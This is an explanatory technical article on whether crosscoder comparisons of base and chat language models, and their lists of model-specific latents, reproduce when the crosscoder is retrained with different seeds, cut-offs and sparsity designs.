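# Do crosscoder comparisons of language models give the same answer when retrained?

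## Crosscoders and the claims drawn from them

A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of two language models at once to find where the models differ inside. The usual pair is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model that a developer made by training the base model further, which is called fine-tuning. This kind of comparison is called model diffing, after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines changed between two versions of a file. It is appealing because a list of changes should take less work to examine than a whole new model, and if fine-tuning introduced an unwanted behavior, that behavior ought to be on the list.

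But the list comes from a training run, which is partly random. If a second run on the same two models gives a different list, at least some entries on the first list reflect the run rather than the models. How much that matters depends on how crosscoders work and what people conclude from them.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than the vector has entries. Each concept has its own direction in the vector space, and the directions overlap somewhat. This works as long as few concepts are present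 at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list. Each place on the list is a latent. It has an activation f that changes from token to token and a decoder vector d that stays the same, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of f·d over all latents, plus a constant. Training adjusts encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

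|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f |d|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is an L1 penalty on every active latent, proportional to its activation and weighted by λ. The penalty includes the decoder vector's length |d| because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. The formula contains no term for meaning. People interpret a latent after training by reading the passages on which it is most active and guessing the concept, or "feature", that it represents.

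### One activation, two decoders

The crosscoder comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the sparse autoencoder to several sets of activations. They presented the work as a preliminary note, on a level with results shown at a lab meeting. To compare models A and B, one runs the same text through both and collects two vectors for each token, a and b. Every latent has two encoder vectors, e_A and e_B, and its activation is

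f = ReLU(e_A · a + e_B · b + constant)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This gives a single number for both models. The decoders, by contrast, are separate: each latent has a vector d_A for rebuilding a and a vector d_B for rebuilding b. If a latent's activation on some token is 3, it contributes 3·d_A to one reconstruction and 3·d_B to the other. The two vectors may point in different directions. What makes the latent one thing rather than two is that it is active on the same tokens for both models.

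In the L1 crosscoder the quantity to minimise is

|a − â|² + |b − b̂|² + λ Σ f (|d_A| + |d_B|)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder is nearly a sparse autoencoder on the two activation vectors joined end to end. The difference is in the last bracket, where the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, while an ordinary autoencoder would penalize the length of the joined decoder vector, √(|d_A|² + |d_B|²).

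For a latent whose two decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 0.2, the sum gives a penalty of 1.2 per unit of activation, and removing the shorter vector lowers it by 0.2. The joined length gives a penalty of about 1.02, and removing the shorter vector lowers it by only 0.02. The sum therefore pushes training harder to shrink a weak second vector to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, calls this a key design choice because summing encourages latents that belong to one model, while the joined length does not produce them. So whether model-specific latents appear depends partly on the form of the penalty.

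The other common form of sparsity, BatchTopK, has no such penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder scores every latent on every token by f (|d_A| + |d_B|), ranks all the scores in a batch of n tokens, keeps the highest n·k and sets the rest to zero. Each token therefore has k active latents on average, though complicated tokens can have more and simple ones fewer. After training, the ranking is replaced by a fixed threshold that keeps the average near k. An auxiliary loss revives "dead" latents, which have stopped being active on any token. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues set k to 100 in a dictionary of 73,728 latents.

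### Sorting latents by decoder length

If a concept occurs in only one of the models, a latent for it doesn't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so its decoder vector for that other model should end up close to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, then sorted the latents by comparing the lengths of their two decoder vectors. The latents fell into three clear groups. Most had vectors of similar length and counted as shared, while between four and five thousand for each model had an appreciable vector for that model only.

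Lindsey and colleagues also found that the two decoder vectors pointed the same way in nearly all the shared latents, which fits the idea that both models use the concept alike. In a few thousand, however, the correlation was very low or even negative. The note's examples of model-specific latents are striking, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked them. Most of the other model-specific latents made no immediate sense to the people who looked at them.

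Later work puts the comparison of lengths into one of two formulas:

R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

Δnorm = ½ (1 + (|d_A| − |d_B|) / max(|d_A|, |d_B|))

Δnorm and R both range from 0, when only model B's vector has any length, to 1, when only model A's does, and both equal 0.5 when the lengths are equal. They also have nearly the same name, relative decoder norm or relative norm difference. Their origin is unclear too, because Minder and colleagues credit Δnorm to the 2024 note, while Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, credit R to it.

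The two scales differ between the fixed points. Lengths of 1 and 0.2 give R = 1/1.2 = 0.83, but Δnorm = ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.90. An R of 0.8 means that the shorter vector is a quarter as long as the longer one, which gives a Δnorm of 0.875. Whenever model A's vector is the longer one, Δnorm = 1.5 − 1/(2R). A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore much stricter for R, where the shorter vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longer one, than for Δnorm, where it can be up to a fifth as long.

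The cut-offs in use differ by more than that. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive when its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues use Δnorm, with chat-only from 0.9 upwards, base-only up to 0.1 and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A much looser line appears in the work of Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, who compared an ordinary "dense" model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They drew the lines at 0.3 and 0.7. Put on a common footing, taking the first of these as a cut-off on R, they look like this:

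| Source | Model-specific if | Shorter vector, as share of longer | Upper cut-off as R | Upper cut-off as Δnorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | R above 0.95 or below 0.05 | about 5% or less | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Minder and colleagues | Δnorm at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 | 20% or less | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Δnorm above 0.7 or below 0.3 | less than 60% | 0.63 | 0.70 |

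Changing the cut-off can change the count without any retraining, as seems to have happened with one published crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published the weights. They counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same latents with their own bands and counted 265 and 98, which lowers the ratio of chat-specific to base-specific latents from nearly four to one to less than three to one. Another 1,369 latents fell in the gaps between the bands and were classed as neither shared nor specific. That is about five times the number of chat-specific latents, so somewhat looser cut-offs could have changed the totals further.

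How much the choice of cut-off matters depends on the shape of the distribution. If the latents form three well-separated groups, moving the cut-off within the gaps between them barely changes the counts. Chaudhari and colleagues did not see three clear groups, and their claim rests on the counts, with 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the dense one. The claim may well hold at a stricter cut-off, but they published counts for only this one. Fixed cut-offs can also treat the two models unequally. In Gemma, the chat model's activations are larger than the base model's, and Minder and colleagues observed that this shifts the whole histogram towards the chat side, which leaves ordinary shared latents closer to one cut-off than to the other.

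Some researchers rank the latents instead of using a cut-off. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models from different developers, and took the 500 latents with the most extreme R on each side. The median R on the Llama side was 0.884, so fewer than 250 of those latents would pass the 0.95 test, though more than half pass the Δnorm test of 0.9. On the Qwen side, the median R was 0.173 and the limit equivalent to that Δnorm test is 0.167, so fewer than half pass. Ranking is sensible when the aim is to find latents to examine, but it fixes the number of latents in advance, so that number cannot be treated as a result.

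### Three kinds of conclusion

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from these sorted latents, and an unstable crosscoder would not damage them equally.

The narrowest claim is that a particular latent exists. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, latent 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions and inactive on a rude remark about French people. When they added its decoder vector to the chat model's activations, a method known as steering, the model at first declined to explain how to make cheese. This is fairly good evidence that the direction affects the chat model's behavior, but it does not show that another run would contain the same latent. Checking that would require matching latents across runs by their directions or activations, because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary and their numbers do not correspond.

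Other claims concern how many latents are specific to each model, or which model has more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found near-identical numbers for the two models they compared. Kissane and colleagues did not, and the Anthropic group took that as a sign that the symmetry probably came from the particulars of its own models or training setup. Even a stable count doesn't show that retraining finds the same latents, since two runs could each yield 134 chat-only latents and have none in common. The count could also vary because runs divide a concept differently. Minder and colleagues describe several refusal latents with different triggers, and a run that divided refusal into two latents, or into eight, would give a different count for what might be the same change in the model.

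The broadest conclusion is that the models differ in some behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken, using a design that reserves part of the dictionary for each model, report a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Kassem and colleagues studied ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. They took the top three latents by R for each model and argue that the latents they recovered cause the quirks. Anyone can check claims like these without the crosscoder by asking both models the same questions and comparing the answers. A difference found this way holds whether or not a retrained crosscoder finds the same latent. But steering one model shows only that a direction can bring out a behaviour in that model, not that the other model lacks it, so Kassem and colleagues also steered the base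 models.

### What can change between two runs

The narrowest kind of retraining changes only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The seed can determine the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. Minder and colleagues started each latent with the same vectors for both models, so every latent began at R = 0.5 and any that ended up model-specific became so during training. They also report that the initial length of these vectors was crucial for the crosscoder to converge. They used a length of 0.05 for the L1 version and 1.0 for BatchTopK.

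Besides the seed, a researcher chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity (λ or k), the length of training and the design (L1 or BatchTopK, with or without reserved or designated latents). The design can affect the results far more than everything else. On the same Gemma pair, with the same dictionary size and roughly the same number of active latents per token, Minder and colleagues counted 3,176 chat-only latents with L1 and 134 with BatchTopK.

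Comparisons between published crosscoders usually mix several of these changes. Kissane and colleagues and Minder and colleagues both trained L1 crosscoders on the same layer of the same two models. By the same cut-off, the first has 265 chat-only latents and the second has 3,176. The second dictionary is four and a half times as large, so the count rose by much more than it would have in proportion to dictionary size. The two crosscoders also differed in training text, amount of training text, sparsity and starting lengths. Kissane and colleagues had also left out Gemma's official chat formatting, and many of the chat-only latents in the later crosscoders are active mainly on that formatting's marker tokens. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing formatting and the smaller dictionary as reasons for the lower count, but they did not do a run that separates the two. They also say they can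 make no definitive claim about the effect of dictionary size and sparsity.

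## Measuring whether latents reappear, and what single-model autoencoders show

A clean test of a crosscoder's list of differences is to train the crosscoder twice on the same two models, changing only the random seed, and check whether each latent from the first run reappears in the second. This requires a rule for deciding when latents from different runs count as the same. Researchers developed such rules for sparse autoencoders trained on a single model's activations, and most seed experiments so far have also used those autoencoders. Their results provide a baseline, but any conclusion about crosscoders drawn from them is an inference.

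### Finding a latent's counterpart

A latent's decoder vector gives its direction in activation space, and the usual way to compare two latents is to take the cosine of the angle between their decoder vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. The best match for a random direction among 73,728 others has a cosine of only about 0.1.

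There are two common ways to pair latents once all the cosines are known. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent of the first run with the most similar latent of the second, even if that latent already has a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents in the first run have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the same latent in the second run and resemble nothing else there. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both as found, while one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with a dissimilar latent. One-to-one matching also takes a lot of time and memory. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI reported that matching dictionaries of 131,000 latents took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

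On ordinary autoencoders, the choice of matching method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got essentially the same share of reappearing latents with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 98% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both.

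The last step is to set a threshold. Most studies use a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. EleutherAI chose it because it excluded over 99% of the latents that had different partners when matched by encoder vectors than by decoder vectors. It is also well above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. No pair then reached 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's pairs formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so moving the threshold a little within the gap between them would not change the results much.

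Studies also summarise the matches differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average of each latent's best cosine, the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count of latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both exceed 0.7 and lead to the same partner. An average of 0.7 could mean that every latent has a best cosine of 0.7, or that half are at 1.0 and half at 0.4. Even the same measure can vary between write-ups. EleutherAI's post gives 53% shared latents for a pair of autoencoders on the small model Pythia 160M, while the later paper by Paulo and Belrose gives 42% for what looks like the same setup and almost the same rule. A ten-point gap between two papers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

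### Two decoders and a label

A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for each model, so comparing latents from two runs gives two cosines. Requiring both to exceed 0.7 is reasonable for shared latents but not for model-specific ones. A chat-only latent's base-model vector is close to zero, so its direction may be mostly noise. An alternative is to join each latent's two decoder vectors end to end and compute a single cosine, which gives shorter vectors less weight. If the chat and base vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1 in both runs, the base vectors get only about 1% of the weight.

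A latent's partner in the second run must also carry the same label. In an invented example, the first run has 100 chat-only latents. For 60 of them, the second run has a latent that points in nearly the same direction, but only 36 of those partners are chat-only. The reappearance rate is 60% for finding the concept again, and 36% for also attributing it to the chat model alone. Claims about what fine-tuning added depend on the second rate.

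The other 24 partners may have missed the cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin. With a cut-off of 0.9 on Δnorm, a latent at 0.91 in the first run and 0.88 in the second has lost its label but barely changed. If a latent moves from 0.95 to 0.5, the runs contradict each other, because in the second run the concept is common to both models. A seed test should therefore report the partners' relative decoder norms as well as the number that pass. Few partners would pass by chance. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, 134 of 73,728 latents are chat-only, so a partner picked at random would have the label less than 0.2% of the time.

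### When one latent becomes several

One-to-one matching assumes that a concept takes up one latent in each run. This assumption fails under feature splitting, when one run divides a concept into more latents than another does. If one run has a broad latent for refusals and another has four narrow ones, the broad latent can match only one of the four, and the other three count as new.

With this threshold, a broad latent can fail to match any of the narrow latents it combines. Suppose the broad latent's vector is the sum of n narrow vectors, all equally long and at right angles to one another. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√n. For two narrow vectors the cosine is 0.71, which just passes, but for three it is 0.58, so the broad latent appears to have no match.

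Real fragments tend to point in similar directions, which raises the cosine. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. One autoencoder had a single latent for beer-related objects. A dictionary trained by another method had five latents with cosines above 0.7 to the beer latent, for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Nearest-neighbour matching that starts from these five narrow latents could count them all as found, but one-to-one matching could pair the beer latent with only one of them. The example compares two training methods rather than two seeds, but the matching problem is the same.

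Activations can help recognise such cases, because a narrow latent should be active on some of the tokens where the broad one is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares two latents by multiplying their activations token by token, averaging the products and normalizing the result. This measure would suit crosscoders well, since each crosscoder latent has one activation per token, shared by both models. It wouldn't replace the check on the label, though, because activations don't show how long the two decoder vectors are.

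Lim and colleagues matched latents by direction, then checked the matches by comparing activations. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with a latent's second-best match was 0.03 or less. At least in those autoencoders, latents with a high cosine similarity responded to the same text.

Two latents could still respond to the same text but affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests for this by ablation, removing a latent's contribution and observing how the model's output changes. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test alongside how many have a high cosine. For a chat-only refusal latent, one could steer the chat model with the decoder vector from each run and check whether both vectors make it refuse the same requests.

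An analysis may also be stable when its latents are not, but the evidence for that is thin. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies autoencoders on networks that solve physics equations and reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds. Its measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across retrained physics networks, but this was not a test across retrained autoencoders, so it does not establish that two autoencoders with different latents lead to the same causal conclusions.

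### How often latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders, which keep exactly the k strongest latents on each token, on one component of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. A latent counted as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. In a second run, 42% of latents reappeared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30%.

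The share of latents without a counterpart falls only slowly as runs are added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the decline and found that it levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs one added.

Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that recur in more runs have better descriptions on average, but a convincing description of a single latent is weak evidence that it would reappear. The same caution applies to the interpretable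 chat-only latents that people present as crosscoder findings.

#### Width and the form of sparsity

In the Pythia experiments, wider dictionaries had a smaller share of reappearing latents. The comparison between Pythia and Llama is weaker evidence about width, because the model changes too. Choi and colleagues found a similar decline on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. For TopK autoencoders, the average cosine between learned and true directions fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 directions to 0.18 with about 12,000. At the larger size, the autoencoder had mostly failed to find the true directions, so there is no reason to expect two runs to agree.

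At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an autoencoder with 15 latents on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They wanted a short list of reasoning steps, so they averaged the activations over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a one-to-one partner with a cosine above 0.7. They attribute the agreement to the small dictionary, which is plausible, but averaging over sentences also removes much of the detail that separate runs could divide differently.

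Agreement between runs also depends on how sparsity is imposed. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders with an L1 penalty than between TopK autoencoders at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of L1 autoencoders had found over 90% of latents in common, but with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training harder because a small change in the weights can abruptly switch a latent on or off. If the same pattern held for crosscoders, L1 crosscoders would be more reproducible than BatchTopK crosscoders. They would not necessarily be more accurate, since a bias in the L1 penalty could produce the same spurious latents in every run.

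Agreement between seeds can also be high because a dictionary is redundant, since a latent is easier to match when many others point the same way. Choi and colleagues tested a version of their method without the part that discourages near-duplicate latents. On CLIP, this version produced 5,564 duplicates in a dictionary of about 12,000, yet its average cosine between seeds was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the complete method.

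#### Which latents are stable

An average also hides large differences between individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one run reappeared in the other 95. The mean was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

Latents in the unstable group were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable group, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

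Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed across runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space. This suggests comparing the whole regions covered by two crosscoders' chat-only latents, even when individual latents don't match. But the region in GPT-2 was large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the full space, so finding it again is a weak result. Finding the smaller region covered by a hundred or so chat-only directions again would be more informative.

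#### Training length and prediction from one run

Some instability may occur because training stopped too early. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M using three seeds and compared them at several points in training. They labelled a latent stable if it had a partner in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither, and left the rest unlabelled. With k = 64, 15% of the labelled latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. As a share of all latents, 64% were stable at 1 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement rises with longer training.

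But longer training did not help in every setting. With k = 256, only 3.4% of latents were stable after 1 billion tokens. Most of the dictionary was dead by then, but even among the latents still in use, only about 16% were stable. Pythia 70M's activation vector has 512 entries, so this setting allows half as many active latents as there are entries to reconstruct. Such a loose limit may leave many solutions that work about equally well. The Gemma crosscoder of Minder and colleagues has 100 active latents, a much smaller share of its 2,304 entries per model.

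Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run, which would be useful for crosscoders because retraining them takes a lot of compute. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each latent, such as how often it is active. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, meaning how similar a latent's decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

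The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its success rate fell to 41%, worse than guessing, but rose to 77% after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to fit the new model. Using it on crosscoders would first require several crosscoder runs to show which latents are stable.

#### Training for consistency

Choi and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the problem with a method called ConSDL. An ordinary autoencoder computes its activations in one pass through the encoder, and these are often not the best ones for the current dictionary. ConSDL has no encoder. It searches for the activations that best reconstruct each input under an L1 penalty, recalculates their sizes without the penalty, and then updates the dictionary. A further term pushes apart latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

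Choi and colleagues tested the method on two vision models and two small language models, with three seeds each. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.84, and the average correlation between their activations was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six existing kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure. So the latents' directions were hardly more reproducible than those of the best alternative, and the larger gain was in how closely the activations of matched latents agreed. They did not test large models or crosscoders, and the search adds computation to training.

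### Agreement from a common start

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They compared language models with versions trained further to accept images. Instead of a crosscoder, they took an existing autoencoder for the language model, continued training it on activations from the image-capable model, and measured how far each decoder vector turned. To check that the result did not depend on one run, they repeated the training with a different seed and data order for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a Google model built on Gemma 2 2B. The mean cosine between latents with the same index in the two runs was 0.93, and only 0.44% of latents had their closest match at a different index.

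The latents' numbers correspond between the two runs because both began from the same dictionary, taken from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for the Gemma 2 models. In independent runs, the numbers would not correspond at all. Further training left most of the starting dictionary in place, and Batra and colleagues class 96% of its latents as preserved.

Two runs can therefore agree without learning the same thing. If a latent ends each run with a cosine of 0.965 to its starting direction, and the two runs move it in unrelated ways, the cosine between the two results is still about 0.965², or 0.93. This matches the reported average.

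The ten latents that Batra and colleagues highlight are better evidence. Nine of them were in the quarter of their layer's latents that had turned furthest from their starting directions. Across the whole dictionary, the cutoff for that quarter is a cosine of about 0.88 with the starting direction. If two runs turned a latent that far in unrelated ways, the cosine between the two results would be less than 0.78. The mean for the ten was 0.98, so both runs seem to have turned these latents in the same way. This is good evidence that training is repeatable from a given starting point, but it does not show that a run from random weights would find the same latents.

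Batra and colleagues trained one autoencoder from random weights, on a different image-capable model. When they removed its top ten latents for spatial relations one at a time, the model's accuracy on spatial questions hardly changed on average. Removing ten latents one at a time from the autoencoder that started from inherited weights lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. But they had to choose the two sets of latents by different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

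Researchers can also overlook that the autoencoders they compare started from the same weights. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every autoencoder in Gemma Scope with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to an earlier success in matching Gemma latents across neighbouring layers. A seed test for crosscoders should therefore change the initial weights and, ideally, the data order. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, as did Lim and colleagues, who acknowledge that this probably made their runs easier to match.

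### From autoencoders to crosscoders

The main results measure different things on different autoencoders:

| Source | Autoencoder | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Latents with the same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
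| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Average chance of a decoder match in another run | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents, k = 64 | Latents with a decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 15 latents | Latents with a one-to-one match above 0.7 | 93% |
| Choi and colleagues | Four small models, about 3,000 to 12,000 latents | Average cosine of matched latents | 0.84 |
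| Batra and colleagues | PaliGemma 2, 16,384 latents per layer, common start | Average cosine of latents with the same number | 0.93 |

None of these estimates how often model-specific latents reappear, because they all cover a whole dictionary, and the latents of interest in a crosscoder may be only a small fraction of it. The Gemma crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents out of 73,728, so the average over all its latents would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points between a second run in which all 134 reappeared and one in which none did.

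The autoencoder studies also don't test whether the label "model-specific" is reproducible. In a crosscoder, that label depends on the ratio of the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. The studies compare only the directions of decoder vectors, and many autoencoders fix every decoder vector at length 1. A latent's direction could be perfectly reproducible while the ratio varied from run to run.

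It is unclear whether model-specific latents should be more or less stable than average. Those that respond to chat formatting are active in every conversation, and latents that are often active and contribute much to the reconstruction tend to reappear. A latent for one narrow kind of refusal is active less often and might behave more like the unstable latents in GPT-2. The shared latents in the same pair of crosscoders would be a better baseline than any autoencoder, because the models, training text and dictionary size would be the same. If 60% of the chat-only latents and 90% of the shared latents had a match in a second run, none of those factors could explain the difference.

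## How the training objective could make model-specific latents unstable

When both models have a concept, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a separate latent for each model. Separate latents make the concept look model-specific, and arithmetic on the training objective suggests that the choice between the two options could be arbitrary for L1 crosscoders.

### One shared latent or two separate ones

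Suppose a concept has activation f on some token and decoder vectors d_A and d_B in the two models. As a single shared latent it adds this to the penalty, leaving out the factor λ:

f (|d_A| + |d_B|)

The alternative is a pair of latents that both have activation f. One has the decoder vectors d_A and zero, the other has zero and d_B. Together they add

f (|d_A| + 0) + f (0 + |d_B|) = f |d_A| + f |d_B|

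which is the same amount. With f = 2 and vectors of length 1, both versions cost 4. The reconstructions are identical too, since model A gets f·d_A and model B gets f·d_B either way. Minder and colleagues, who give this derivation, conclude that the two solutions have exactly the same loss. Two latents of this kind, one for each model but with the same concept, are mirror latents.

There are also intermediate solutions, in which one latent has all of d_A and a fraction c of d_B, and another supplies the rest of d_B. The total penalty and the loss are the same for every value of c. If d_A and d_B are equally long, the first latent's Δnorm is 1 − c/2, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The latent would count as specific to model A with c = 0.1 (Δnorm 0.95), as neither specific nor shared with c = 0.5 (0.75), and as shared with c = 0.9 (0.55).

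The tie arises because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths. Lindsey and colleagues note that, in crosscoders spanning several layers of one model, this penalty in effect measures the sparsity of feature-layer pairs. In a comparison of two models, the pairs are latent-model pairs, and one shared latent makes two of them, as do two model-specific latents. Penalizing the length of the two decoder vectors joined together would break the tie, because the penalty would be 2√2, or about 2.8, for the shared latent and still 4 for the two model-specific latents. But adding the lengths is also what allows model-specific latents to appear at all.

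A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active latents, which puts splitting at a disadvantage. The shared latent takes up one of the k slots per token, while the mirror latents take up two, leaving one fewer for other latents. Splitting also halves the scores that decide which latents stay active. In the example, the shared latent scores 4 and each mirror latent scores 2. If the cutoff for that batch is 3, the shared latent stays active and both mirror latents drop out.

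### Shared concepts that look model-specific

Minder and colleagues describe two errors that the L1 penalty can cause. Both produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also has.

In Latent Decoupling, the concept is present in the base model's activations, but other latents reconstruct it there. Their example is a concept with the same direction in both models that is active on different, overlapping sets of text. Refusal could be such a concept, if both models refuse some requests and each also refuses some that the other answers. An easily interpretable dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for the overlap, a chat-only one and a base-only one. But two latents are enough for the same reconstruction, a chat-only latent that is active wherever the chat model has the concept and a base-only latent that is active wherever the base model has it. With activations of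 2 and vectors of length 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| Where the concept is active | Three latents: number active | Three latents: L1 penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Base model only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is equal in every row, but the two-latent version uses one fewer dictionary latent, so L1 training may favor this misleading version when dictionary space is short. BatchTopK favors the three-latent version because that version uses one fewer active latent on every token in the overlap, though Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an extra latent in the dictionary.

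This could mislead a seed test. If one run finds the two-latent version and another finds the three-latent version, both have a chat-only latent with the same direction. Matching by cosine would count these as the same latent with the same label, although the first is active on all the chat model's refusals and the second only on those that the base model doesn't share. Comparing their activations would reveal the difference.

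Complete Shrinkage can occur when a concept contributes less to the base model's activations than to the chat model's. The penalty may then push the base decoder vector all the way to zero, and the part of the base activation that this vector should have rebuilt stays in the reconstruction error. A simplified calculation shows how. Take a latent with activation 1 whenever the concept is present, and let g be the concept's strength in one model's activations. The decoder length x that minimizes

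(g − x)² + λx

is g − λ/2, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore takes the same amount off both vectors, which matters more for the shorter one. With λ = 0.4, strengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model give decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0.1. The true strengths correspond to a Δnorm of 0.85, but the learned lengths give 0.94, which passes the chat-only cut-off of 0.9. At a base strength of 0.2 or less, the base vector disappears completely.

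This calculation does not depend on the initial weights, so Complete Shrinkage should give the same wrong label in every run with the same λ. Good agreement between seeds would therefore not rule out this error. A run with a different λ could give a different label, because the threshold depends on λ. The effects of Latent Decoupling could depend more on the seed, because several solutions have the same penalty.
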